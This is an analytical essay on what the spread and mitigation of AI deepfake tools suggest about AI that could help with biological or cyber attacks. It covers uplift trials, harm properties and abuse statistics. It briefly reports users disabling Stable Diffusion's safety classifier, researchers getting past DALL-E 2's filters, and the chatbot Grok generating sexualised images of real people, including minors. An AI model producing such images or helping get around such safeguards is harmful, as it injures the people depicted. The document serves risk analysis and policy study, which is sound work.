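# What deepfake mitigation does and does not predict for AI that helps with biological or cyber attacks

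## What is being compared, and why would one case predict the other?

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Much of the abuse involves intimate deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos made without the person's consent. Nearly all the people shown are women and girls. Before 2022, making a convincing intimate deepfake usually took skill, time or many pictures of the victim. That year, companies released AI systems that turn a typed description into a realistic picture, and one of them, Stability AI, let anyone download its system. By the end of 2023, someone could make an intimate deepfake just by uploading a photograph to a website.

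The other half of the comparison is weapons-grade capability, meaning AI assistance that lets people cause mass casualties or cripple essential services when they otherwise could not. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help relatively ordinary people make and use biological weapons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took this as an early sign that models with dangerous abilities would eventually become widespread. Anthropic runs its models on its own service, but other developers publish theirs. Princeton Engineering (2024) described the language models Llama-2 and Mixtral, which anyone can download and customise, as a step below the leading closed models, and expected the gap to narrow. Image generators have already gone from guarded services to free downloads, which is why people who worry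 about weapons keep referring to them.

### The releases of 2022

OpenAI began showing its image generator DALL-E 2 to a small number of trusted users in April 2022. The model ran on OpenAI's own computers, so every request went through the company. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit images from the training data, used techniques to stop the model from producing photorealistic faces of real people, refused prompts and uploads that its filters flagged, and had both staff and software monitor for misuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, and a wider trial version followed in July. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone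 used DALL-E 2 to make intimate deepfakes of specific people at scale.

Stability AI, a startup, by contrast released its own generator, Stable Diffusion, with open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training. They are open when anyone can download, run and alter them, which means the developer can neither recall the model nor monitor its use. (Journalists and developers often call such models "open source".) Stability AI gave the weights to approved researchers first and planned a public release for 22 August 2022. Somebody leaked them a few days early, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who wrote about the episode later that year. Stable Diffusion became freely available less than five months after the guarded DALL-E 2 appeared.

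The public version was a file of a few gigabytes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier, on by default, that removed unwanted pictures. Users could switch the classifier off, and the company told them they could "readily" adjust its settings.

Stability AI had serious reasons for releasing Stable Diffusion openly. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told a columnist whose piece ran in the Taipei Times (2022) that control of such models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that open release lets other developers use, integrate and adapt a model to build things of their own. The columnist worried that Stable Diffusion was free and took much less skill than Photoshop, even if Photoshop might still produce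 a better fake of a politician.

At first, most people had some protection because Stable Diffusion could not produce their likeness. It could depict celebrities because its training data contained many pictures of them. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Andy Baio (2022) describes trying and failing to generate portraits of himself. On 26 August, four days after Stable Diffusion's public release, Google announced DreamBooth, a technique for training an image model to depict a new person or object from three to five pictures. Google's researchers withheld their code because malicious people might use it to mislead viewers. Eleven days later, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division released a public version for Stable Diffusion. Baio used it that autumn to train the model on 30 photographs of himself, which took about 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents. He predicted that people would do the same with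 pictures of former partners and co-workers.

They did, and soon they no longer needed to train anything. Entrepreneurs used open models to build websites and apps that "undress" photographs for customers with no technical knowledge. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the research company Graphika, identified 34 such providers whose websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Lakatos attributed their growth mainly to open image models becoming more capable and accessible. He noted that without these services, customers would have had to host and run the models themselves. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) counted nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined sites where hobbyists share altered models and found almost 35,000 variants built to depict identifiable people,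 which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Of 2,000 variants studied more closely, 96% depicted women.

Nudifying tools had been spreading since 2017, and Photoshop is much older. But from 2022, abusers needed to know less and could target more ordinary people.

### Prevention, mitigation and adaptation

Prevention means keeping a harmful capability from existing or from reaching those who would misuse it. OpenAI's training filters and its control over DALL-E 2 were prevention. Mitigation means reducing the number, spread or damage of misuses once the capability is public. Reddit's 2022 ban on several forums for AI-generated pornography was mitigation, because the model was already on its users' computers. The word has nearly the opposite meaning in climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions at the source and adaptation means living with the warming that happens anyway.

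*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows the climate distinction and makes it more exact. It describes a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a further impact, measured in lives or money, for example. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on the first two steps, by changing what developers build or who gets it. Adaptation acts on the other three, and the paper defines it as reducing the expected harm while "holding fixed" which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

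There are three kinds of adaptation, depending on the step they act on. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. Defence reduces the initial harm when such use occurs, and remedy reduces the further harm that follows. The table applies this scheme to intimate deepfakes and to a cyber attack on essential infrastructure. Most of the cyber attack examples come from Bernardi and colleagues.

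| Kind of intervention | Intimate deepfakes | Cyber attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train the model without sexual images | Build models that refuse to help with attacks |
| Diffusion | Keep the model behind a company's service | Release the model in stages |
| Avoidance | Prosecute makers; refuse payments to undressing services | Agree across borders to track and prosecute attackers |
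| Defence | Block the image before others see it | Find and repair software flaws first |
| Remedy | Compensate and support the victim | Backup power for hospitals; rapid repair |

Bernardi and colleagues put criminal punishment in the avoidance row, even though a court acts after the harm, because the threat of a penalty can deter people from committing the act. Under this scheme, a punishment that deters nobody has not reduced harmful use.

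They acknowledge that where the "initial harm" falls is partly a matter of choice. For intimate deepfakes, blocking uploads is a defence if the harm begins when other people see the picture. But if making the picture is already a violation, as many victims would say, blocking uploads comes too late and only avoidance is left.

Prevention and mitigation do not exactly match the two halves of the scheme either. When a model-sharing website deletes variants that depict real women, it is mitigating, because the underlying capability has long been public. But the deletion is also a diffusion intervention, because it changes who can get a harmful tool. Much of the work against deepfakes came after the capability was public, but adaptation can also start earlier. Bernardi and colleagues mention US government research programmes that paid to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds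 software flaws.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that the earlier steps get harder to control as training gets cheaper, which is one reason to rely on the later ones. The computing to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards fail, and some developers leave them out. Restricting a capability also limits its good uses, since a model that can't answer virology questions can't help a virology student. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controlling capabilities, never as a replacement.

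### Four inferences from images to weapons

People draw at least four conclusions about weapons from this history. Each depends mostly on one premise, but people usually argue about a different one.

The hopeful inference goes like this:

1. Since 2022 anyone has been able to make realistic deepfakes, and society has coped.
2. Societies cope with new technology through a general process of adjustment, which works whatever the new capability is.
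3. So society will cope when weapons-grade capability becomes public.

The first premise is disputable. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a later Graphika report (Patane, 2026), found that undressing services "continue to proliferate, expand, and adapt" despite regulation and moderation, and a woman whose pictures they have used may not think "society has coped" applies to her. But the argument depends mainly on the second premise. Bernardi and colleagues come close to it when they write that society "typically adapts" to the risks of new technologies, citing the fall in pedestrian collisions and in smoking in the United Kingdom. A reader who replied to Casper and colleagues in 2022 had a similar idea, that the technology should be left alone and legislation and law enforcement should deal with the harms.

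The British examples are less comforting than they first seem. Each accident or illness was terrible for somebody, but none stopped society from learning, and the learning was slow. Measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the danger. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that adaptation may come too late where leaving a pathway to harm unchecked, even for a time, does irreversible damage. That warning is the best reason not to draw the hopeful inference, even though their work also supplies a premise for it.

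The pessimist starts from the same events and reads them as a defeat:

1. Society failed to keep deepfake tools from abusers, and failed to stop the abuse afterwards.
2. Weapons-grade capability is a harder case of the same problem.
3. Whoever fails at the easier case will fail at the harder one.
4. So society will fail to contain weapons-grade capability.

Casper and colleagues made a version of this argument within months of the release. They wrote that how quickly the image models became open and abused "does not bode well for the arrival of more capable AI systems". Cyrus Hodes (2026) argues similarly in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, after the chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour. Some of the images showed minors, and such material is not protected speech anywhere. Hodes writes that this was "in every sense,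 an easy case" and that the response still failed. He then turns to biological and cyber risks as the harder cases to come.

The comparison depends on what "harder" means, because it can refer to how difficult an act is to prevent or to how much harm a single failure does. Hodes's case was easy in that everyone agreed it was wrong, but agreement is only one of the things that make a problem easy. Deepfakes are hard to prevent partly because an abuser needs only a photograph and a web browser. Making a biological weapon takes much more. Harvard's Belfer Center still counts laboratories, trained people, specialised equipment and suppliers of synthetic DNA as barriers to misuse, although it finds these barriers weakening. Preventing the act may therefore be easier for biology than for deepfakes, even though a single failure would do far more harm.

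It also matters how hard anybody tried. Casper and colleagues report that the police told some victims of sexual deepfakes simply to "go offline". A failure caused by indifference is poor evidence of what governments can do when they are frightened. Casper and colleagues themselves thought that similar problems with more powerful models might be more avoidable, and Hodes wants governments to build a rapid-response network before the harder cases arrive.

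A sceptic about the whole exercise will have lost patience by now:

1. Intimate deepfakes harm people one at a time and need little beyond software. A weapon can harm thousands at once, and a biological one needs materials and laboratory work.
2. Every lesson of the deepfake years depends on features in which the two cases differ.
3. So those years tell us nothing about weapons.

The differences are real, and they matter a great deal to what a policy must achieve. But the word "every" makes the second premise too strong, because some of what happened in 2022 had nothing to do with sex or pictures. Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion once strangers had copied the file, and the same is true of a language model that can help with virology. To support the sceptical conclusion, one would have to show that each lesson depends on one of the differences, not just list many differences.

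What remains is the selective inference:

1. Each measure against deepfakes worked or failed because of conditions that we can identify.
2. Some of those conditions hold for biological or cyber attacks, and some do not.
3. Where the conditions recur, the measure will tend to fare as it did before.
4. So some lessons carry over to weapons and others do not.

This argument is useful only if it identifies which lessons carry over, since nobody doubts that some do. It depends mainly on its first premise, which is harder to establish than it looks. The deepfake case happened only once, and several things changed together, so it is not always possible to tell which of them made the difference. Kamachee and colleagues found far less sexual use of the version of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI had trained on filtered data, but they allow that changes to the model's design or its users' tastes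 may also have contributed.

Their own paper makes this kind of selective inference between two similar cases. Casper, who helped write the gloomy 2022 essay, is one of its two lead authors. The paper responds to what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that once one unsafe model is public, safeguards on the next are pointless. It replies that friction, meaning added effort, skill, cost or risk that discourages misuse without making it impossible, still reduces harm. It applies this reasoning from image generators to video generators, where the victims, the motives and even some of the websites are the same. AI that helps someone make a pathogen is a much less similar case, and the paper's evidence is not enough on its own to extend the conclusion to it.

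A lesson from deepfakes carries over to a biological or cyber weapon only if the conditions that made it true for deepfakes also hold for the weapon. Matching conditions do not guarantee that it carries over, because the weapon may introduce something new that makes the lesson false. This test applies equally to comforting and bleak lessons.

One lesson from deepfakes is that a filter stops few determined abusers if users can switch it off. This was true of Stable Diffusion because people had the whole system on their own machines, the filter was a separate piece of software, and some users wanted what it blocked. All three conditions can hold for an open-weights language model and someone planning an attack, so the lesson carries over. The lesson that quick removal limits the damage carries over less well. To the extent that it holds for pictures, it does so because much of the injury comes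 from more people seeing them, and websites can take them down. The second condition fails for an infection, which websites cannot remove.

Biological and cyber attacks also need separate answers, because a condition that fails for one may well hold for the other. Much of a cyber attack can take place on computers, just as making a deepfake does, and the tools for it can be copied and spread in the same way. An attack with a pathogen requires laboratory work.

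## Are deepfake harms bounded, individual and recoverable, and how do weapons differ?

A harm can be bounded, individual or recoverable without being all three, and deepfake harms have only some of these properties. People who worry less about public deepfake tools than about public weapons tools usually assume that each abuse hurts one person, does limited damage and can mostly be put right afterwards. If so, society can let some abuses happen, respond to them and improve, but nobody would reason that way about an epidemic.

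### Six properties of a harm

The size of one incident is the harm that a single act of misuse does if nobody repeats it. An incident is bounded for society when courts, hospitals, banks and other institutions can deal with it and keep working. A murder is bounded for society in this sense, though not for the victim.

The number of people who would attempt an act if they had the means is separate from the harm it does. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm of a success. An act that hardly anyone wants to commit can therefore have a higher expected harm than one that millions commit.

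Incidents are independent when one does not make the next more likely and no common cause makes many of them happen together. Insurers depend on independence. Suppose 10,000 people each face an uncertain loss whose standard deviation equals its average. If the losses are independent, the insurer's typical error in predicting the total is about 1%. If every pair of losses has a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error is about 10%, and signing up more customers barely reduces it.

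A harm spreads by itself when it grows without anyone choosing to spread it. People can pass on a virus before they know they have it, but a picture spreads only if somebody reposts it.

The remaining two properties concern repair. A harm can be undone if a later action restores what was there before. Money can compensate for it if a payment leaves the victim, in their own judgement, as well off as if the harm had never happened. For example, a burnt delivery van can't be restored, but the price of a new one leaves its owner roughly as well off as before. A harm is irreversible if it can be neither undone nor compensated for.

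The table compares five kinds of misuse on all six properties. Ransomware, in the third column, is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays.

| Property | Intimate deepfakes | Deepfake fraud | Ransomware | Attack on power or hospitals | Transmissible pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one incident | One person, sometimes a group of classmates | Usually thousands of dollars, occasionally tens of millions | One organisation and its customers | A hospital, a city or a region; possibly deaths | From nobody to millions of people |
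| Independent? | Mostly, but a new tool can set off many at once | Mostly | Partly; victims share software and suppliers | Partly; sites share equipment and networks | Separate attacks perhaps; infections within one, no |
| Spreads by itself? | No; people repost it | No | Usually not, but some programs copy themselves | Failures can cascade | Yes |
| Can it be undone? | Removal limits viewing but rarely ends it | Sometimes, if a bank stops the transfer | Locked files, often; leaked data, no | Service, yes; deaths, no | The outbreak may end; deaths, no |
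| Can money compensate? | In part | Largely | Largely, unless patients die | For damage, not for deaths | For lost income, not for deaths |
| How many would attempt it? | Very many | Many, for profit | Fewer, mostly organised criminals | Few, mainly states and their proxies | Very few |

Cyber attacks are hard to classify in these terms. An organisation with good backups can often restore its files, though it can't take back data that the attackers have already published. Most ransomware gangs attack one organisation at a time, but the WannaCry program of 2017 copied itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file, and it disrupted hospitals across England. Victims usually lose money and working days, but in 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death the year before by delaying a blood test.

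Attacks on the power supply have so far been easier to recover from than people feared. In December 2015 attackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An outage of several weeks would be more dangerous, because water, heating and hospitals all need power. The spare capacity and rapid repair that Bernardi and colleagues suggest would save lives only to the extent that they restored power in time.

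Biological weapons also differ from one another in how far their harm spreads. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an anthrax attack harms only the people it reaches. With a transmissible pathogen, each victim can infect others. If every infected person infects two more, one case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection. Quarantine and vaccines can end an outbreak, but Covid-19 killed millions of people before it became manageable. Few people would want to start a pandemic, since it would probably reach their own country and families. This reluctance is a real but fragile protection, because a single person who does not share it might be enough to start one.

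### Four hard cases

The deepfake columns of the table look mild by comparison, and some victims would find them insulting. Sextortion, or blackmail with a sexual image, has ended in suicide. CBS News reported in *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* that Elijah Heacock, a teenager, died shortly after receiving an AI-generated nude picture of himself with a demand for $3,000.

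The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation, knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after financial sextortion, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Nobody knows how many of these deaths involved deepfakes, and in many sextortion cases the offender has tricked the boy into sending a real picture. But NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* also describes offenders who make a fake picture when a child refuses to send a real one, so refusing protects children less than it used to.

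Financial sextortion is growing. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 36,000 reports in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. By August 2026 it had received over 40,000 more, according to the Associated Press article *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*, published in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

When sextortion leads to suicide, there is usually some time, however short, between the threat and the death. The Cyberbullying Research Center, in *Sextortion and Teen Suicide*, says young people should be able to disclose threats without fear of prosecution or school discipline. The fear of discipline is reasonable. Fortune (2025) described a school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, where investigators found AI-generated nudes of eight girls and two adults. One of the girls, aged 13, later faced a disciplinary hearing herself. Help can sometimes stop the harm from growing, and institutions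 can make it worse, but a death is not recoverable.

Images that circulate for years are a different kind of counterexample, because the victim survives but the harm continues. Pictures of one abused child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC. In 2025, more than half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos that companies reported to the CyberTipline were repeats. Many of these files record real abuse, but deepfakes are just as easy to copy.

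Strictly speaking, a deepfake image does not spread by itself, because each new copy needs a person who chooses to make it. This matters for policy because people can be deterred from sharing the image and websites can block them, whereas a person who passes on an infection has made no choice that anybody could deter. It matters much less to the victim, who cannot find everyone sharing the image or persuade them to stop. Websites recognise a known image by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, but AI makes this less effective because offenders can generate new images whose hashes are on no list. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such material, reports that the foundation's analysts often see new images of well-known victims. Even removing every copy of an image would not make the people who had already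 seen it forget it.

Large frauds weaken the case that deepfake harms are bounded and recoverable, but less than their size suggests. According to Fortune (2024), an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering and design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* puts Arup's profit for its latest financial year at $66 million, so the loss was more than a third of that. Yet the company told ENR that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or operations. The criminal in such a fraud can take only what the victim is able to transfer, and a full refund would leave the firm about where it was. It is unclear whether Arup will get one. The investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the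 University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

Of the harms deepfakes cause, loss of trust in genuine recordings is the hardest to call individual. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, named part of the problem the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Once people know how easy recordings are to fake, a politician caught on a real one can claim it is fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later tested this in survey experiments with American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about it, but little or none when people had watched a video. The video result is mildly reassuring, but it may not last, because they ran the experiments before convincing AI video became common.

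This harm comes from everybody knowing that the capability exists, rather than from any particular incident, and it has no particular victim. Taking down a picture does nothing about it, and a court would not know whom to compensate. But the harm arrives gradually, which gives courts and newsrooms time to find better ways of checking what they receive.

Deepfake incidents are also not fully independent, because people with no other connection may use the same tool to make them. Sexualised images from the chatbot Grok multiplied because one company had made them easy to produce.

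The claim that deepfake harms are bounded, individual and recoverable holds only in a narrower form. A single incident, even one involving ten people or $25 million, does bounded harm to society because schools, courts and companies carry on, but some incidents do irreversible harm to the victim. The loss of trust affects society as a whole and does not fit the description at all. A government that responds to deepfakes only after the fact is therefore taking a risk that the country can survive, but it is partly risking other people's lives.

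### What the counts measure

Enough bounded incidents can still add up to great harm. Most of the evidence for this comes from counts that have risen very fast and need careful interpretation.

CyberTipline reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The last jump looks like an explosion of abuse, but Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting possible abuse images in data for training AI. Those reports contained nothing that the police could use to find an offender or a victim. More than 182,000 of the others concerned people who possessed AI abuse images, generated them or tried to. NCMEC divides these further:

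- about 145,000 reports of users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, where the report included no text prompt;
- about 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt in an attempt to generate such images;
- about 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed them.

The figure for 2025 is 7,000, 182,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the definition. Another 133,000 reports mentioned AI without enough detail to tell how anyone had used it. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the earlier totals are also mixed, because they include material such as guides to grooming children along with images.

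The number of reports also differs from the number of images, and from the number of children harmed. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the material they received. The companies that sent it had labelled only about 11,000 files as AI-generated, so the count depends heavily on who reviews the files. Over roughly the same period, NCMEC identified more than 275 children as direct victims, which would have been a national emergency if one attacker had harmed them all in a day. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

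IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported a 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, from 13 found by its analysts in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The percentage is so large partly because the 2024 count was so small. The severity of the videos is at least as worrying as the increase, since 65% of the AI videos fell into the gravest category in British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos.

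The increase is much smaller when still images and videos are counted together. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 for 2025, up 14%. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. In 2025 the IWF found 4,586 still images, so if it counted the same way in both years, stills fell by about a third while videos rose sharply.

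The fall ended in the first half of 2026, when the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as criminal, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). These figures cover only images that the IWF's analysts find and assess, so they leave out those that never leave somebody's computer, and they may count the same child many times. AI images made up only 1% of the abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025.

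Children's own reports are a closer measure of how many people have been hurt. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives figures from Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken offline. The service received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, and 420 in the first six months of 2026. The rise could be partly because more children know about the service, and the figures leave out the many victims who never tell anyone.

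The CyberTipline has no equivalent for adult women, so researchers rely instead on signs of demand, such as the millions of visitors to undressing websites. Kamachee and colleagues also cite a count of 52 Telegram groups, with at least a million users between them, that gave access to such services. Visitors and group members have not necessarily made a picture of anyone, but these numbers support the "very many" in the table better than a count of arrests would.

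Fraud is the easiest of these harms to add up because the losses are in money. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 listed AI separately for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. The losses equal those from 35 frauds as large as the one against Arup. The total covers false profiles and documents as well as cloned voices and videos, so deepfakes account for only part of it. But victims often cannot tell whether a swindler used AI, and the FBI acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to iTnews's *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

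None of this gives a total to compare with the expected harm from a pandemic. But it does show that a limit on the harm from each incident doesn't mean the problem is small. It also shows that deepfakes are easier to respond to than a rare catastrophe in one respect, because the harm happens continually and people can count it and adjust their response as it occurs.

### Irreversibility and the limits of compensation

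*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, gives an economic reason for treating irreversible choices with extra care. In its example, a planner can preserve a piece of land or develop it. She can still develop the land later if she preserves it, but she cannot undo development. When better information is on the way, preserving has an additional value because she will be able to act on what she learns. The paper shows that this holds even for a planner who is not averse to risk and cares only about average results.

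Publishing a model's weights has the same structure, since the developer can delay publication but cannot reverse it. In an invented example, release brings benefits worth 10 this year. Next year there is a 90% chance that the model turns out harmless and brings another 20, and a 10% chance that it helps attackers and causes harm of 150. Releasing now is worth 10 + (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 150) = 13 on average. If the developer instead waits a year, finds out which kind of model it has, and releases only a harmless one, the average is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing now would do more good than harm on average.

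The result depends on learning something during the wait. If nobody knows more after a year, a release then is worth only 3, and the developer should have released at once. The same is true if release is the only way to find out. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports delay only when people use the time to test the model.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, separates two ideas of irreversibility in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). In the first, from Arrow and Fisher, it makes sense to pay something to keep an option open. The second concerns the loss of things with no adequate substitute, such as a species or a sacred place. He also warns that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own, a point that advocates of caution tend to skip. If a developer withholds a model that would have sped up the search for a treatment, some patients may die in the meantime,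 and their deaths are as irreversible as those caused by an attack. For catastrophes, Sunstein wants governments to consider how likely the disaster is, how large it could be (including the disruption that follows it) and what the precaution costs.

Deepfakes can also cause irreversible harm, since Elijah Heacock's death is as final as any death in a pandemic. Weapons differ because they combine irreversible harm with a very large incident that spreads by itself, so one mistake kills a great many people before anyone can correct it.

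Compensation works well enough for financial losses. If those who cause such losses must pay for them in full, perhaps society can permit the risk and compensate people afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues say a remedy can even leave people financially better off than before, as when someone who loses a job to AI receives more than the job paid. In that example, the person who suffered the loss also receives the money.

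Money cannot compensate a victim who has died. A payment to the family may support the children and acknowledge that a wrong took place, which are good reasons to make it, but it compensates only the family for their own loss. The threat of having to pay may deter careless companies. This is a form of prevention, and it works only if a company believes it will have to pay and could afford to.

People do accept small risks of death for money. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed, economists say that they value a "statistical life" at $10 million. By the same reasoning, a company that exposed 340 million Americans to an extra one-in-a-million risk of death would owe them $10 each, or $3.4 billion in total. This is quite a sensible way to decide how much to spend on safety. But the workers agreed beforehand to a small risk, and almost none of them would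 sell their lives for $10 million. Likewise, the $10 compensates people only for bearing the risk. Suppose the risk comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 340,000 people. If the attack happened, the people killed would have received only $10 each, and most of the country would have had no say in the arrangement.

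## What can AI now contribute to biological and cyber attacks?

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an attack that kills hundreds of thousands of people, but in 2026 researchers ran many tests of what people and programs can do with AI that they could not do without it. AI models can now break into a well-defended test network on their own. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, though the evidence that AI doesn't help with it became weaker over the year.

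### What a model adds

A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads adds no risk if a library book explains it just as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open model as the extent to which it increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. This is the difference in expected harm with and without the model, given existing defences. If a company's backups would defeat an attack with or without AI, the model adds no risk there.

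Uplift, a narrower idea than marginal risk, is how much using an AI system raises a person's chance of success compared with using the tools already available. A model can provide little uplift and still carry a high marginal risk if it makes attacks so cheap that people attempt many more of them.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including intimate deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks, and found that earlier studies had mostly failed to measure marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as the automated search for software flaws, where society had experience with older tools. They expected these assessments to change as models and defences changed.

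The test's weakness grows over time. Once a model is public, it becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next one. Suppose that ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous one. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the chance about sixfold. A developer may still be right that withholding its own model would achieve little when an equally capable one is already public. But somebody should also compare today's models with a fixed starting point.

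The marginal risk from AI is easy to see for intimate deepfakes, because the model produces the harmful content itself. A model that helps with a biological weapon provides only one of several things an attacker needs, and the others limit how much the model can add to the risk.

Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is about 3%. A model that made success at one stage certain would double that to about 6%, the most that help with a single stage could achieve. If one of the other stages had only a 1% chance of success, the whole attack's chance could not exceed 1%. But a model that gave modest help at every stage, raising each chance from 50% to 75%, would raise the total to about 24%. Sceptics who point to a stage that remains difficult despite AI therefore need to show how difficult it is, and that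 AI is not making it easier too.

### From biological information to harm

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker roughly has to learn what to make and how, get equipment and biological material (including synthetic DNA, which some suppliers check before selling), do the laboratory work, make enough of the agent, and release it. Chatbots help most obviously with the first stage. They can also advise on the later ones, but a person has to act on the advice.

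Biologists also use more specialised AI systems called biological design tools, which predict things like a protein's structure or a mutation's effect. An attacker who wanted a pathogen unlike any in nature would need such tools, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer. The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of one such tool, AlphaFold, and could make little sense of what she found. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents will soon operate these tools for people and explain the results in ordinary language.

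### Trials with novices

When the task stays on a computer, AI clearly helps beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, all concerning the knowledge stage, and had up to 13 hours for the hardest. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts with internet access had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

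A laboratory trial gave a different result. The non-profit Active Site ran it for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

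This result is serious evidence against the expectation that chatbots would turn beginners into virologists, because the trial was long and preregistered. But nine successes are too few to rule out much. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to detect it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a positive trend, with the AI group doing better at 16 of 17 steps. Its pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

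A later look at the records weakens the sceptical reading further. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The work was done for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, together with the research institute RAND. On one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right components and only 12 had then succeeded at the bench, which looked like a shortage of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count.

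The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate the benefit of good planning, since people who planned well were probably also more capable at the bench. Better advice doesn't guarantee more successes, and only a new trial with current models could show whether it produces them. But the finding that AI did not help in 2025 is no longer evidence that people fail because they lack hands-on skill.

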